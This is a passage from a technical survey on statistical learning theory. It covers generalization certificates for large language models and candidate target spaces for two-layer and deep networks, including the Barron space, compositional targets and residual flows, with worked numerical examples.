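This bound matches a lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, so no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The first term vanishes when L\* is zero, leaving the fast realizable rate, and dominates when L\* is large, giving the slower agnostic rate.

If d = 10 and n = 10,000, the expression without the constant and the confidence term is 0.001 when L\* = 0, 0.002 when L\* = 0.001, and 0.021 when L\* = 0.4. A class whose best function errs on at most about d/n of the inputs is therefore as good as one that contains the target, apart from a constant factor. This allowance shrinks as the sample grows.

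The theorem establishes the form of the dependence, but it is not practical for planning experiments. The constant in the main statement is 7 × 10⁸, so even for the simplest classes, the bound on the error rate falls below 1 only with billions of examples.

### Certificates that need no assumption about the target

All these guarantees apply before anyone has looked at the data. Someone who has already trained a model can do something simpler, which is to test it on cases that played no part in training. If the model makes mistakes on 3% of 10,000 fresh cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

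R(f) ≤ 0.03 + √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.042

The true error rate is therefore at most about 4.2%, or about 3.3% by an exact binomial calculation. This bound requires no knowledge of the hypothesis class or the target, only that the test cases are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be used. If the tester tries 1,000 models on the same cases and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all of them, but it rises only to 5.2% if the best model's observed error is again 3%.

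The standard argument still holds here. If the trained model has a risk of at most 4.2%, then so does the best function in its class. The test therefore shows that the class contains a good function, so we don't have to assume it.

Compression bounds, such as the one for short programs, give a similar certificate from the training data itself, with a penalty for the model's length in bits. Many of these bounds belong to the PAC-Bayes family, which weights the possible models by a prior fixed before seeing the data. The first useful bounds for language models came in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), where "non-vacuous" means better than random guessing. They required such severe compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*,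 counted individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, which gave them far more data points. They could then use Meta's LLaMA2 models with no change except rounding the weights to about two bits each. On a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens they obtained these upper bounds:

| Model | Bits of loss per token | Error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
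| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model fits the data best but has the weakest guarantee, because the penalty on the error rate grows with the model's size in bits. At two bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 billion bits, so its penalty is roughly √(14 × 10⁹ × ln 2 / (2.4 × 10¹²)), or about 0.06. For the 70-billion-weight model it is about 0.20. The bounds also apply only to new continuations of contexts already in the data, whereas a held-out test covers new contexts too.

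Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used the variance of the loss to get a sharper bound. In an illustrative case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the gap between training and test loss is at most about 1.8 nats. The bound on the gap is almost as large as the training loss, but the two together are still well below the loss from random guessing, about 11 nats. If the data grows in proportion to the number of weights, the bound tightens as models grow. *Requential Coding* (2026), which compresses models using training data they generate themselves, reports bounds that also tighten with scale and improve on the earlier ones based on four-bit weights.

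Some recent certificates are less informative. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by its internal features rather than its weights. Its upper bound on the loss of GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. These bounds are valid but too loose to be much use in judging how good the models are.

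The tightest results are for fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and trained it on tasks where a program can check the answer. They first trained a large update to the model without regard to its description length, then trained a much smaller update to reproduce the first one's behaviour and rounded its parameters to a few levels. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the description length of the final update, however much capacity the search used. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence was 9–51% above that of the base model, and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy of the compressed model.

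By their formula, a penalty of 0.08 on the 456,285 mathematics questions allows an update of about 6,600 bits, less than a kilobyte. The base model adds nothing to the penalty because it is treated as fixed before the questions were drawn. This may be a weakness, since the questions come from public collections and the base model may already have been trained on some of them. The bound also assumes that the questions the model is used on resemble the training questions. For a new distribution, Zhu and colleagues require a fresh labelled sample. If the model was chosen independently of that sample, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains, as in the held-out test.

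### Promises made in advance

These certificates need no assumption about the target because they include a measured loss. Finzi and colleagues split the test loss into the irreducible error, the amount by which the training loss exceeds it, and the gap between training and test loss. Generalisation bounds address only the gap. If the class is poor, the training loss will be high, which can be measured without knowing the target. A tight bound on the gap then correctly certifies that the model is bad.

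Before training there is no measured loss to rely on, so we again have to assume that the class comes close to the target. Expecting a tight compression bound also requires assuming something about the target. Similarly, someone who predicts 3% error on a held-out test needs a reason to think that the class contains a function that good.

Such predictions matter when data are expensive. In the bin example, we could calculate that a thousand examples give an error of 0.0033 because we knew that the target had slope 1. For a straight line ten times as steep, the approximation error of m bins is a hundred times larger, and reaching the same total error takes ten thousand examples. An engineer who knows a limit on the slope can work out how many measurements are needed before taking any. Without a limit, the engineer has to collect data, train a model and test it to find out whether there are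 enough measurements.

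## Choosing a target space for two-layer networks

To promise in advance how well a neural network will do, we need a limit on the target that plays the part of the engineer's limit on the slope. Choosing one means choosing a target space, a set of functions to which we assume the target belongs, usually with a norm that measures how large or complicated each function is. The simplest case is the two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of m neurons and averages their outputs:

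f(x) = (1/m) [a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)]

The input x has d coordinates. Each neuron has an outer weight a, a vector w of inner weights and an offset b. The activation function σ is either sigmoidal, going from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from −∞ to ∞, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z).

### Why universal approximation is too weak

The largest candidate is the space of all continuous functions on a bounded region. In *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989), George Cybenko proved that for any continuous function on the unit cube and any ε > 0, some two-layer network is within ε of the function at every input. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved this independently. This universal approximation property seems to settle whether a network class contains a function close to the target.

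Universal approximation gives no reason to prefer networks, because polynomials also have this property, as Weierstrass showed in 1885, and so do histograms and Gaussian kernel methods. It also doesn't specify the number of neurons m or limit the size of the weights. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) explain why the weights matter in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*. A network with very large weights may fit the sample only because large positive and negative terms cancel at the sample points. At other inputs these terms may not cancel, and the output can be far from the target.

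To bound the size of the network, we have to restrict the target function, most obviously by requiring it to be smooth. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) considers functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. A single architecture with about ε^(−d/s) weights, up to a logarithmic factor, can approximate all of them to within ε. The construction lays a grid over the cube, takes a Taylor polynomial around each grid point and blends the polynomials, so the number of weights is roughly the number of grid points. These networks are deep, but Yarotsky notes that earlier work found the same order for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions.

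Smoothness alone does not allow a much smaller network. Yarotsky's argument for this uses the VC dimension:

1. Place N^d points in the cube, at least 1/N apart, and put a narrow bump on any selection of them. The limit on the derivatives allows bumps of height about N^(−s).
2. Suppose that an architecture can approximate every such function to within a third of the bump height. By checking whether its output exceeds half the bump height, we can read off which points have bumps.
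3. The architecture can therefore produce every labelling of the N^d points, so its VC dimension is at least N^d.
4. A ReLU network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W², so W must be at least of order N^(d/2), which is ε^(−d/(2s)).

The exponent improves to d/s, up to logarithmic factors, if the depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε). An older theorem gives d/s for any depth, but only if the weights change continuously with the target. This condition is restrictive because the best weights can jump when the target changes slightly.

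If ε = 0.1, s = 1 and d = 100, then ε^(−d/s) is 10¹⁰⁰, and even the weaker lower bound is 10⁵⁰. Both figures leave out constants that depend on d and s, but these do not affect the growth as ε shrinks. Halving the error multiplies ε^(−d/s) by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This exponential dependence on d is the curse of dimensionality. Raising s to 50 would reduce d/s to 2, but few people could defend the assumption that fifty derivatives of an unknown target are all small.

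Another option is to restrict the inputs. If they lie on a d-dimensional curved surface inside a much larger space, the lower bound in *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds* (2024) depends on d, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. If the inputs really vary in a hundred directions, we need a different limit on the target.

### What a target space should offer

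E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, take their standard from an older subject, the approximation of functions by piecewise polynomials. There the natural spaces limit the size of derivatives, as Yarotsky's does. A function belongs to one of these spaces roughly when piecewise polynomials approximate it at a certain rate, and the solutions of many differential equations are known to belong. Adding what statistical learning requires gives four demands on a target space for networks:

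- A direct theorem: networks of moderate size approximate every member.
- An inverse theorem: every function that such networks approximate well is a member.
- Low complexity: the members with norm below a given limit cannot fit random signs well, so a finite sample is enough to choose among them.
- Plausible members: there is some reason to think that real targets belong, with a norm that is not too large.

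The direct theorem and low complexity give an error bound, and the inverse theorem ensures that the space is not needlessly small. The last requirement is the only one about the world, and mathematics alone cannot show that it holds.

### Barron's Fourier condition

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, limited how fast the target oscillates. Write the target as a sum of waves, f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω, where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave and f̂(ω) its strength. Then define

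C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

A single wave cos(ω·x) has C_f = |ω|, so doubling its frequency doubles C_f. Barron proved that if C_f is finite, then for any sigmoidal activation and any distribution of inputs within distance r of the origin, some network with m neurons has mean squared error at most (2rC_f)²/m. The exponent of m does not depend on the input dimension d.

No method that combines m fixed functions can match this. Barron showed that, whichever m functions are chosen, the squared error on the unit cube is at least of order m^(−2/d) for some target with C_f below a given limit. With 100 inputs, halving this lower bound takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many functions, while halving the network's bound takes twice as many neurons. The gap arises because exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves share the same frequency |ω|. A fixed list has to include nearly all of them, whereas a network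 can adjust its neurons to the few that the target contains.

Barron also works out which functions qualify. The bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) has C_f of at most √d. A function that varies in only one direction, g(v·x) with |v| = 1, has the same C_f as the one-dimensional function g, whatever d is. For yes-or-no inputs, a decision tree with T nodes has a corresponding constant of at most πTd. Sums of qualifying functions also qualify, and so do products if the factors' strengths |f̂(ω)| themselves have a finite total.

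For functions that depend only on the distance |x|, C_f is typically exponential in d. Barron points out that this can change if the network also receives the squares of the inputs. A function of |x|² then varies in only one direction of the enlarged input space, and its constant becomes a one-dimensional integral. So the size of C_f depends partly on how we present the inputs.

Sufficiently smooth functions also satisfy the Fourier condition, but this guarantee requires more derivatives as d grows. On a bounded region, continuous partial derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down) are enough, which means order 52 for 100 inputs. If we also assume those derivatives are bounded, the earlier theory already applies, and its ε^(−d/s) becomes ε^(−1.92), about the same as the ε^(−2) neurons in Barron's bound. The Fourier condition helps most with functions whose C_f is small for reasons other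 than smoothness.

### The Barron space

E, Ma and Wu named their space after Barron but defined it by the weights of networks instead of by frequencies. They take the inputs from the unit cube and use the ReLU. A function belongs to the Barron space if it is an average of neurons, possibly infinitely many:

f(x) = E[aσ(w·x + b)]

where the expectation is over some probability distribution of (a, w, b). The size of one neuron is |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the inner weights. The Barron norm is the lowest average size among all distributions that represent f. We need the lowest because representations are not unique. For example, adding a neuron and its exact negative raises the average size and leaves f unchanged. For a finite network, the average size of its own neurons is called the path norm, and it is an upper bound on the Barron norm.

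For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the parabola x² equals 2∫σ(x − t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1. This is an average of neurons with a = 2, w = 1 and b = −t, whose sizes 2(1 + t) average to 3. No other representation has a smaller average size, because the curvature at each point t has to come from neurons that bend there. The same calculation gives a norm of at most 3 for the square of the mean of 100 inputs, because the inner weights are 1/100 each and still sum to 1.

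E and Wojtowytsch show that in one dimension, the space contains exactly the functions whose slope has finite total variation, so a member can have kinks but not jumps. In higher dimensions, they prove that a member's slope never exceeds a fixed multiple of its norm, and that its kinks lie along flat pieces such as lines and planes. The distance to a circle in the plane has a kink along the circle, so it is not a member.

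It is easy to confuse this space with Barron's original condition, since authors use his name for both.

| | Barron's Fourier condition | Barron space |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | frequencies of the target | weights of the neurons that represent it |
| Measure of size | C_f | Barron norm Q |
| Depends on the activation function | no | yes |
| Includes ReLU networks with kinks | no | yes |
| Squared error with m neurons | (2rC_f)²/m | 3Q²/m |

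For example, the tent function, max(1 − |x|, 0), is in the Barron space because three ReLU neurons compute it exactly. But its C_f is infinite, because every function with a finite C_f has a continuous derivative and the tent has kinks.

To pass from frequencies to the Barron space, one has to weight high frequencies more heavily. Let γ(f) be the integral of ‖ω‖₁² |f̂(ω)|, with the square of the frequency where Barron has the first power. E and colleagues restate a theorem by which

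‖f‖ ≤ 2γ(f) + 2‖∇f(0)‖₁ + 2|f(0)|

where ‖f‖ is the Barron norm and ∇f(0) the gradient at the origin. According to E and Wojtowytsch, Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, showed that no power below 2 is enough. Some targets therefore satisfy Barron's 1993 condition without belonging to the ReLU space. His theorem still covers them, but it allows the inner weights to grow without limit.

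Other activation functions need other norms. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) equals 1/2 at z = 0, so a neuron with zero inner weights and zero offset could produce any constant and still have size 0. E and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to ‖w‖₁ + |b|. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, replace that sum with an adjustable function of it. If this function grows faster, the space contains only smoother functions, even with the same activation.

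### Sampling neurons

The direct theorem for the Barron space states that, for any function f with norm Q and every m, some network of m neurons approximates f with a mean squared error of at most 3Q²/m. The proof writes f as an average over an infinite population of neurons and builds the network from a random sample of m of them.

1. Because σ(λz) = λσ(z) for positive λ, we can rescale the neurons and sample the large ones more often, until they all have nearly the same size. We can therefore choose a distribution for which the mean squared size is as close to Q² as we like.
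2. On the unit cube, |w·x + b| is at most ‖w‖₁ + |b|, so the output of a neuron never exceeds its size.
3. Draw m neurons independently and average them. At any input x, the average has expectation f(x) and a variance of at most about Q²/m.
4. The same limit holds after averaging over the inputs, whatever their distribution. The expected squared error of the random network is thus at most about Q²/m, and some draw must do at least as well as the expectation.

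The factor of 3 comes from controlling the weights as well as the error. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, the error is below 3Q²/m with probability close to 2/3 or higher. Likewise, the path norm is below 2Q with probability close to 1/2 or higher. These probabilities sum to more than 1, so some draw satisfies both bounds.

With Q = 10 and a target error of 0.01, the theorem gives m = 3 × 100/0.01 = 30,000 neurons in any dimension. Each neuron has d + 2 weights, so 100 inputs require about three million weights. For the square of the mean of 100 inputs, where Q is at most 3, 2,700 neurons are enough. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, the tolerance for which smoothness alone led to 10¹⁰⁰. (Yarotsky's bound is stricter in one respect, because it limits the error at every input and not just on average.)

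Better placement of the neurons would not help much in high dimensions. Barron reports that, for his own class, the worst-case squared error of sigmoidal networks with m neurons and d inputs cannot fall faster than m^(−(1+2/d)), which is m^(−1.02) for 100 inputs.

The space also has low complexity. E and colleagues show that the set of functions with norm at most Q has Rademacher complexity at most 2Q√(2 ln(2d)/n) on n examples, where d is the number of inputs. Raising d from 100 to 10,000 increases this bound by only 37%. The bound does not depend on the number of neurons, so it holds even for infinitely wide networks.

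### The inverse theorem and the link to kernels

E and colleagues' inverse theorem states that if a sequence of two-layer networks, of any width, converges to a continuous function f at every input, and none of their path norms exceeds Q, then f is in the Barron space with norm at most Q. To prove this, they rescale every neuron so that ‖w‖₁ + |b| = 1 and spread the outer weights evenly, so that no |a| exceeds Q. Each network then corresponds to a probability distribution on a closed and bounded set of parameters. Some subsequence of these distributions converges to a probability distribution on the same set, and this limit represents f.

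The theorem would be false without the limit on the path norm, because by universal approximation every continuous function is a limit of networks. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous, but its slope is infinite at 0, so it is not in the Barron space. A network within ε of it everywhere must have a slope of at least 1/(8ε) somewhere, so its path norm must be at least that large. For ε = 0.001, the path norm must be at least 125.

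We must therefore judge how easy a target is to approximate by the total weight the network needs, rather than by its number of neurons. For example, two ReLU neurons can form a steep ramp that approximates a jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 as closely as we like under uniform inputs. A ramp of width 0.003 has a squared error of 0.001, but its path norm is about 1,000, and each further tenfold reduction in error multiplies the path norm by about ten. The Barron space excludes the jump, even though two neurons are enough to approximate it, because the complexity bound depends on the weights.

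E and colleagues also describe the Barron space as a union of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (RKHSs), the natural target spaces of kernel methods. The union contains one RKHS for each probability distribution π over the inner weights and offsets. With π fixed, the learner chooses only the outer weights, as a function a(w, b), and the RKHS consists of the functions produced by those a whose mean square under π is finite.

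So every function in the Barron space is also a reasonable target for some kernel method. But the user of a kernel method has to fix π in advance, without knowing which π suits the target. For instance, a single neuron belongs to the RKHS of any π that gives positive probability to the neuron's own inner weights, but not to the RKHS of a π spread evenly over all directions. A two-layer network can adapt its inner weights to the data, although the theorem does not show that training will find the right ones.

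### How the norm can grow with dimension

The rate 3Q²/m does not contain the number of inputs d, but Q may depend on d. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* describes Barron's constant as exponential in d, which would bring back the curse of dimensionality. Barron writes only that the constant is often exponentially large, and he lists many examples for which it is not. Even when the constant is not exponentially large, moderate growth with d can make the guarantee useless in practice.

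The function exp(−|x|²/2) is one of the favourable cases. It lies between 0 and 1, and its Fourier weights f̂(ω) form the standard normal density, so γ(f) is the expected value of (|ω₁| + … + |ω_d|)² for independent standard normal variables. Each of the d squared terms contributes 1 and each of the d(d − 1) cross terms contributes 2/π. For d = 100,

γ(f) = 100 + 9,900 × 2/π ≈ 6,402

The gradient at the origin is zero and f(0) = 1, so the bound on the Barron norm is 2 × 6,402 + 2, or about 12,800. With this bound, the direct theorem gives 49 billion neurons for a squared error of 0.01. The bound on the norm grows like d², so the number of neurons grows like d⁴. This is much slower than exponential growth, but 49 billion neurons is already too many.

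Barron's 1993 theorem gives a much better bound for the same function. The unit cube lies within distance 10 of the origin and C_f is at most 10, so the squared error is at most 200²/m, and four million sigmoidal neurons are enough. If the inputs are uniform on the cube, far fewer are needed. A typical point is so far from the origin that the mean square of the function is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so a network that always outputs 0 is accurate enough. The theorems give larger numbers because they hold for every distribution of inputs, including those concentrated near the origin, where the function is close to 1.

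12,800 is an upper bound, so the true norm may be smaller. But anyone who uses this criterion to justify a network can claim only what the criterion proves.

### Whether plausible targets belong

For piecewise polynomials, the best evidence that real targets belong to the chosen space came from differential equations. In *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces*, Wojtowytsch (2026) asks whether the Barron space passes a similar test. If we hold the edges of a rectangular plate at fixed temperatures, the steady temperature inside is a harmonic function, a solution of one of the simplest differential equations. In this example, the question is whether the temperature inside is a Barron function whenever the temperature along the edges is.

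In general the solution is not a Barron function, because its slope can grow without limit near the edge, whereas a Barron function has a bounded slope. For the same reason, the solution can fall outside spaces for deeper ReLU networks whenever their norms limit the slope. Still, Wojtowytsch proves that some Barron function comes within about ε of the solution everywhere, with a norm that grows only like log(1/ε). Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the bound on the norm.

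This is nearly as good as membership for justifying a hypothesis class, since the class only has to come within a tolerance of the target. But it is weak evidence about high-dimensional targets, because the positive result covers rectangles in two dimensions and half-spaces in any dimension. The rectangles have too few dimensions for the curse of dimensionality to matter.

### The charge of circularity

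E and colleagues take the view that "a function space is defined by its approximation property". One objection is that if the Barron space is just the set of functions that networks with limited weights can approximate, then such networks approximate its members by definition. One could defend any model class this way. For example, if we call a function "tabular" when small lookup tables approximate it well, a direct and an inverse theorem for tabular functions follow at once, but they give no reason to think that real targets are tabular.

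Part of the answer is that the definition does not include the rate. It requires only that some average over neurons, perhaps infinitely many, equals f. We need a separate proof to show that 30,000 neurons are enough when Q = 10. This result does not favour neurons over other building blocks, because the sampling argument works for any family of functions with bounded outputs. Barron remarks that sine waves achieve the same 1/m rate under his condition, and that he studied sigmoidal networks because they were in common use, not because they were uniquely suited to the task.

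A stronger answer is that we can often tell whether a function belongs to the space without mentioning networks. If γ(f), which depends only on the function's frequencies, is finite, the function is in the space. If the function has an unbounded slope or a curved kink, it is not. The claim that a target has a Barron norm below 10 can therefore be false, and we can sometimes prove it false when we know the target's formula.

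The Fourier criterion is limited as an independent check. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the tent function fails it despite being a network of three neurons. E and Wojtowytsch do not expect it to be sharp, because it ignores both the activation function and the distribution of inputs. Above all, the target of a learning problem has no known formula, and a finite sample cannot determine its Fourier integral. Adding the wave 0.001 cos(ω·x) with |ω| = 1,000,000 changes each output by at most 0.001, too little to detect under ordinary measurement noise, but it can add 1,000 to C_f and at least a billion to γ(f).

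A network that ignores that wave loses at most 0.001 in accuracy. It is therefore more useful to assume that some function of small norm lies close to the target. This is a weaker assumption than that the target itself belongs to the space, and it is less sensitive to details that no one can observe.

Membership in the Barron space alone excludes very little. On a bounded region, the space contains every infinitely differentiable function, even one that oscillates wildly, so knowing that the target belongs to it is hardly more informative than universal approximation without a value for Q. An engineer who can argue that the torque depends smoothly on a few weighted sums of the joint readings has reason to expect a small Q, however many joints there are. If the engineer knows only that the torque is smooth, Q is finite but could be any size, so the theorem does not determine how many neurons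 to use.

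## Choosing a target space for deep networks

The Barron space describes averages of single neurons, and it leaves out some functions that need only one more hidden layer, whose neurons take their inputs from the first. It leaves them out because of where they fold, or change slope abruptly, and not because of how steep they are, since deep ReLU networks with bounded weights also have bounded slopes. A single neuron σ(w·x + b) in the plane folds along the whole line w·x + b = 0, and adding neurons to the same layer only adds more whole lines.

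### A circular fold

*The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rezaei and Wojtowytsch, 2026) gives a physical example. A thin elastic sheet covers the ring between two circles of radius 14 and 15, and both edges stay at height zero. The sheet's energy increases when it bends, when its slope along the rays from the centre differs from 1 (up or down), and when it folds, which adds 0.1 per unit length of fold. A good shape rises with slope 1 to the middle of the ring and then falls with slope 1, with a single circular fold at radius 14.5. Its energy is 2π(ln(15/14) + 0.1 × 14.5), or about 9.54.

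A Barron function has to use straight folds. Whichever lines it uses, at least one ray in seven crosses no fold, several folds, or one fold too near an edge. Per unit of angle, each such ray has an energy at least 1 above that of the best circular fold, while the other rays can be at most 1/7 below it. The excess is therefore at least

2π(1/7 × 1 − 6/7 × 1/7) = 2π/49

or about 1.3% of the total, for any number of neurons.

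A second hidden layer removes the obstacle, because the circular fold is a composition of two Barron functions. The first is the distance from the centre, |x|, which equals π times the average of σ(v·x) over all unit vectors v in the plane. The second maps a distance s to the height 1/2 − |s − 14.5|.

The gap depends on what we measure. For a large class of energies that depend only on a function's height and slope, Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that Barron functions do as well in the limit as any function of bounded slope, because they can round off the folds. A network with one hidden layer can also approximate the circular fold arbitrarily well under squared loss, but only if its path norm grows without limit.

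### Functions built from functions of few inputs

We can also describe the target's structure without mentioning neurons. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, assumes that the target is a chain of functions,

f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀

where each link gᵢ can have many outputs. Every output of gᵢ depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness βᵢ, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Here is such a chain for eight inputs combined in pairs:

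```
                   h7
            /              \
         h5                  h6
       /    \              /    \
     h1      h2          h3      h4
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   x1  x2  x3  x4      x5  x6  x7  x8
```

The tree has seven nodes, and each is an unknown function of two variables. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and no node's output changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. The whole function then has the same property. If we knew only this property, we could store the function to within 0.1 by dividing the range of each of its eight inputs into 5 cells, which requires 5⁸ = 390,625 values. If we also know the tree, we can store each node separately. Errors add up over three levels, so each node must be accurate to 0.1/3. This takes 15 cells per input, or 225 values per node and 1,575 in all. For an accuracy of 0.01, we need 3.9 × 10¹³ values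 without the tree and 157,500 with it.

The saving depends on how strongly the nodes amplify errors. If each node can double a change in its inputs, the errors from the three levels can be multiplied by four, two and one. An error that passes through thirty such levels can grow by a factor of about a billion.

Every function of d inputs is a composition of just one function, itself, so a class of compositions restricts the target only if each function in the composition has few inputs and enough smoothness. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function on the cube can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable, so limiting the number of inputs is not enough. Those one-variable functions can be very rough, which is why the class must also require smoothness.

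Schmidt-Hieber proved that networks can learn such targets at a rate whose exponent depends on the hardest link and not on d. The network's layers need not match the chain's links, since the depth in the theorem grows with the sample size, and we do not need to know the chain's structure. The same target can be written as several different chains, and the theorem gives the fastest of their rates. Schmidt-Hieber's networks are sparse, meaning that the number of nonzero weights is limited. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, obtained similar rates for ordinary fully connected networks, which are easier to build. Their class of targets also includes those of older statistical models, such as sums of one-variable functions and functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs.

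The rate leaves out a constant that depends on the size of the graph. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, defines the class by a dependency graph with a limited number of edges into each node. For example, a sum of two-variable functions, one for each pair among 100 inputs, has a graph with 9,999 nodes, including the inputs. The rate has the same exponent as for a single two-variable function, but the constant may be much larger.

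The claim that real targets have this compositional structure is less well supported than the mathematics. Schmidt-Hieber writes only that it is "conceivable" that many problems on which networks do well have such a structure, and *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (2020) uses the same word. Tang finds the structure hard to justify in empirical economics, where it is usually easier to check whether the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. The structure is easier to justify for the robot arm, because an engineer can calculate the forces one joint at a time, which gives an explicit chain of functions.

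### Residual networks as flows

E and colleagues instead start from a particular kind of deep network and ask which functions it can approximate with limited weights. A residual network has an internal state z, and each of its L layers adds a small correction:

z_(l+1) = z_l + (1/L) U_l σ(W_l z_l)

The state starts as the input padded with zeros, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the final state. As L grows, the corrections merge into a continuous flow, described by the differential equation

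dz/dt = E[Uσ(Wz)]

where the expectation is over a distribution of weights that can change with t. The flow-induced space consists of the functions that such flows produce with a finite norm. To define the norm, E and colleagues replace all weights by their absolute values, track how much the flow can then amplify the state, and take the lowest result among all flows that represent the function. They use the word "norm" loosely and do not check that it has all the properties of one.

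A Barron function with norm Q belongs to this space and has a flow norm of at most 2Q + 1. If two Barron functions have norms A and B, and the first takes values between 0 and 1, their composition also belongs to the space and has a flow norm of at most (A + 1)(B + 1). After rescaling, the composition result applies to the circular fold.

E and colleagues prove their theorems for slightly different spaces. Their direct theorem requires the distribution of weights to change gradually along the flow, which their result on compositions does not guarantee. Their bound on Rademacher complexity uses a third norm, with an extra factor of 2 inside the equation, and they do not know how the space this norm defines relates to the original one. So we cannot directly combine the three results into an error bound for compositions.

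The direct theorem also applies only to extremely deep networks. It gives a squared error of at most ‖f‖²/L^(1−δ), for any δ between 0 and 1, once L exceeds a constant times

(m⁴D⁶‖f‖⁵(‖f‖ + D)²)^(3/δ)

where D is the size of the state and m the number of neurons per layer. For eight inputs we can take D = 10 and m = 1. With a norm of 10 and δ = 1/2, the expression is about 4 × 10⁸¹. Even as δ approaches 1, where the error bound stops improving with depth, it stays above 10⁴⁰. The theorem establishes a rate but gives no usable network size.

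E and colleagues conclude that residual networks can approximate some functions better than two-layer networks. They point to functions whose Fourier constants grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although each is a composition of two functions with moderate constants. This doesn't prove their conclusion, because a small two-layer network can represent some functions with infinite Fourier constants, such as the tent function.

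### The space that weight decay selects

People often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, work out which functions this penalty favours. Different weights can produce the same function but have different penalties. For example, the ReLU neuron aσ(wx) computes the same function with a = 9 and w = 1 as with a = w = 3, but a penalty of (a² + w²)/2 equals 41 in the first case and 9 in the second. The representation cost of a function is the lowest penalty among all networks that compute it.

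For networks with L layers of weights, Ongie and Parhi define a penalty equal to the sum of squared weights divided by L, and do not penalize the offsets. They extend this penalty to limits of networks and call the set of functions with finite penalty the native space. For L = 2 (one hidden layer), this space is closely related to the Barron space.

With more than two layers, the unit ball, the set of functions with penalty at most 1, may not be convex. Take L = 3, with two inputs and two outputs, and let the penalty be the sum of squared weights divided by L. A network that returns (σ(x₁), 0) needs one weight of size 1 in each layer, so its penalty is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The same is true of (0, σ(x₂)). Their average carries both signals at half strength. If we spread the halving evenly over the three layers, each signal adds (1/2)^(2/3), or 0.63, for a total of 1.26. A lower bound by Ongie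 and Parhi shows that no network can represent the average with a smaller penalty. The unit ball therefore contains both functions but not their average. With L = 2, each half-strength signal would add only 1/2, and the average would stay in the ball.

Deep networks with weight decay thus favour functions that pass information through few channels. In networks without activation functions, as L grows, the cost tends to the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions it uses. Arthur Jacot has conjectured that for ReLU networks the limit is similarly the width of the narrowest intermediate stage through which the function can pass. The proof that the ball is not convex requires at least two inputs and two outputs, so it does not cover regression with a single output. Ongie and Parhi also leave open whether some ordinary norm is equivalent to their measure.

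Adding a layer never removes a function from the native space, because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t lets a network pass values through unchanged. Going from two layers to three strictly enlarges the space. The proof uses a pyramid, which in the plane is

f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

Four neurons in the first hidden layer compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and one neuron in the second combines them into the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). A network with one hidden layer cannot reproduce this pyramid on the whole plane, because the pyramid's folds end at its corners. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the folds run from edge to edge, and one hidden layer of eight neurons is enough. Whether a target belongs to the space for one-hidden-layer networks can therefore depend on the region of inputs.

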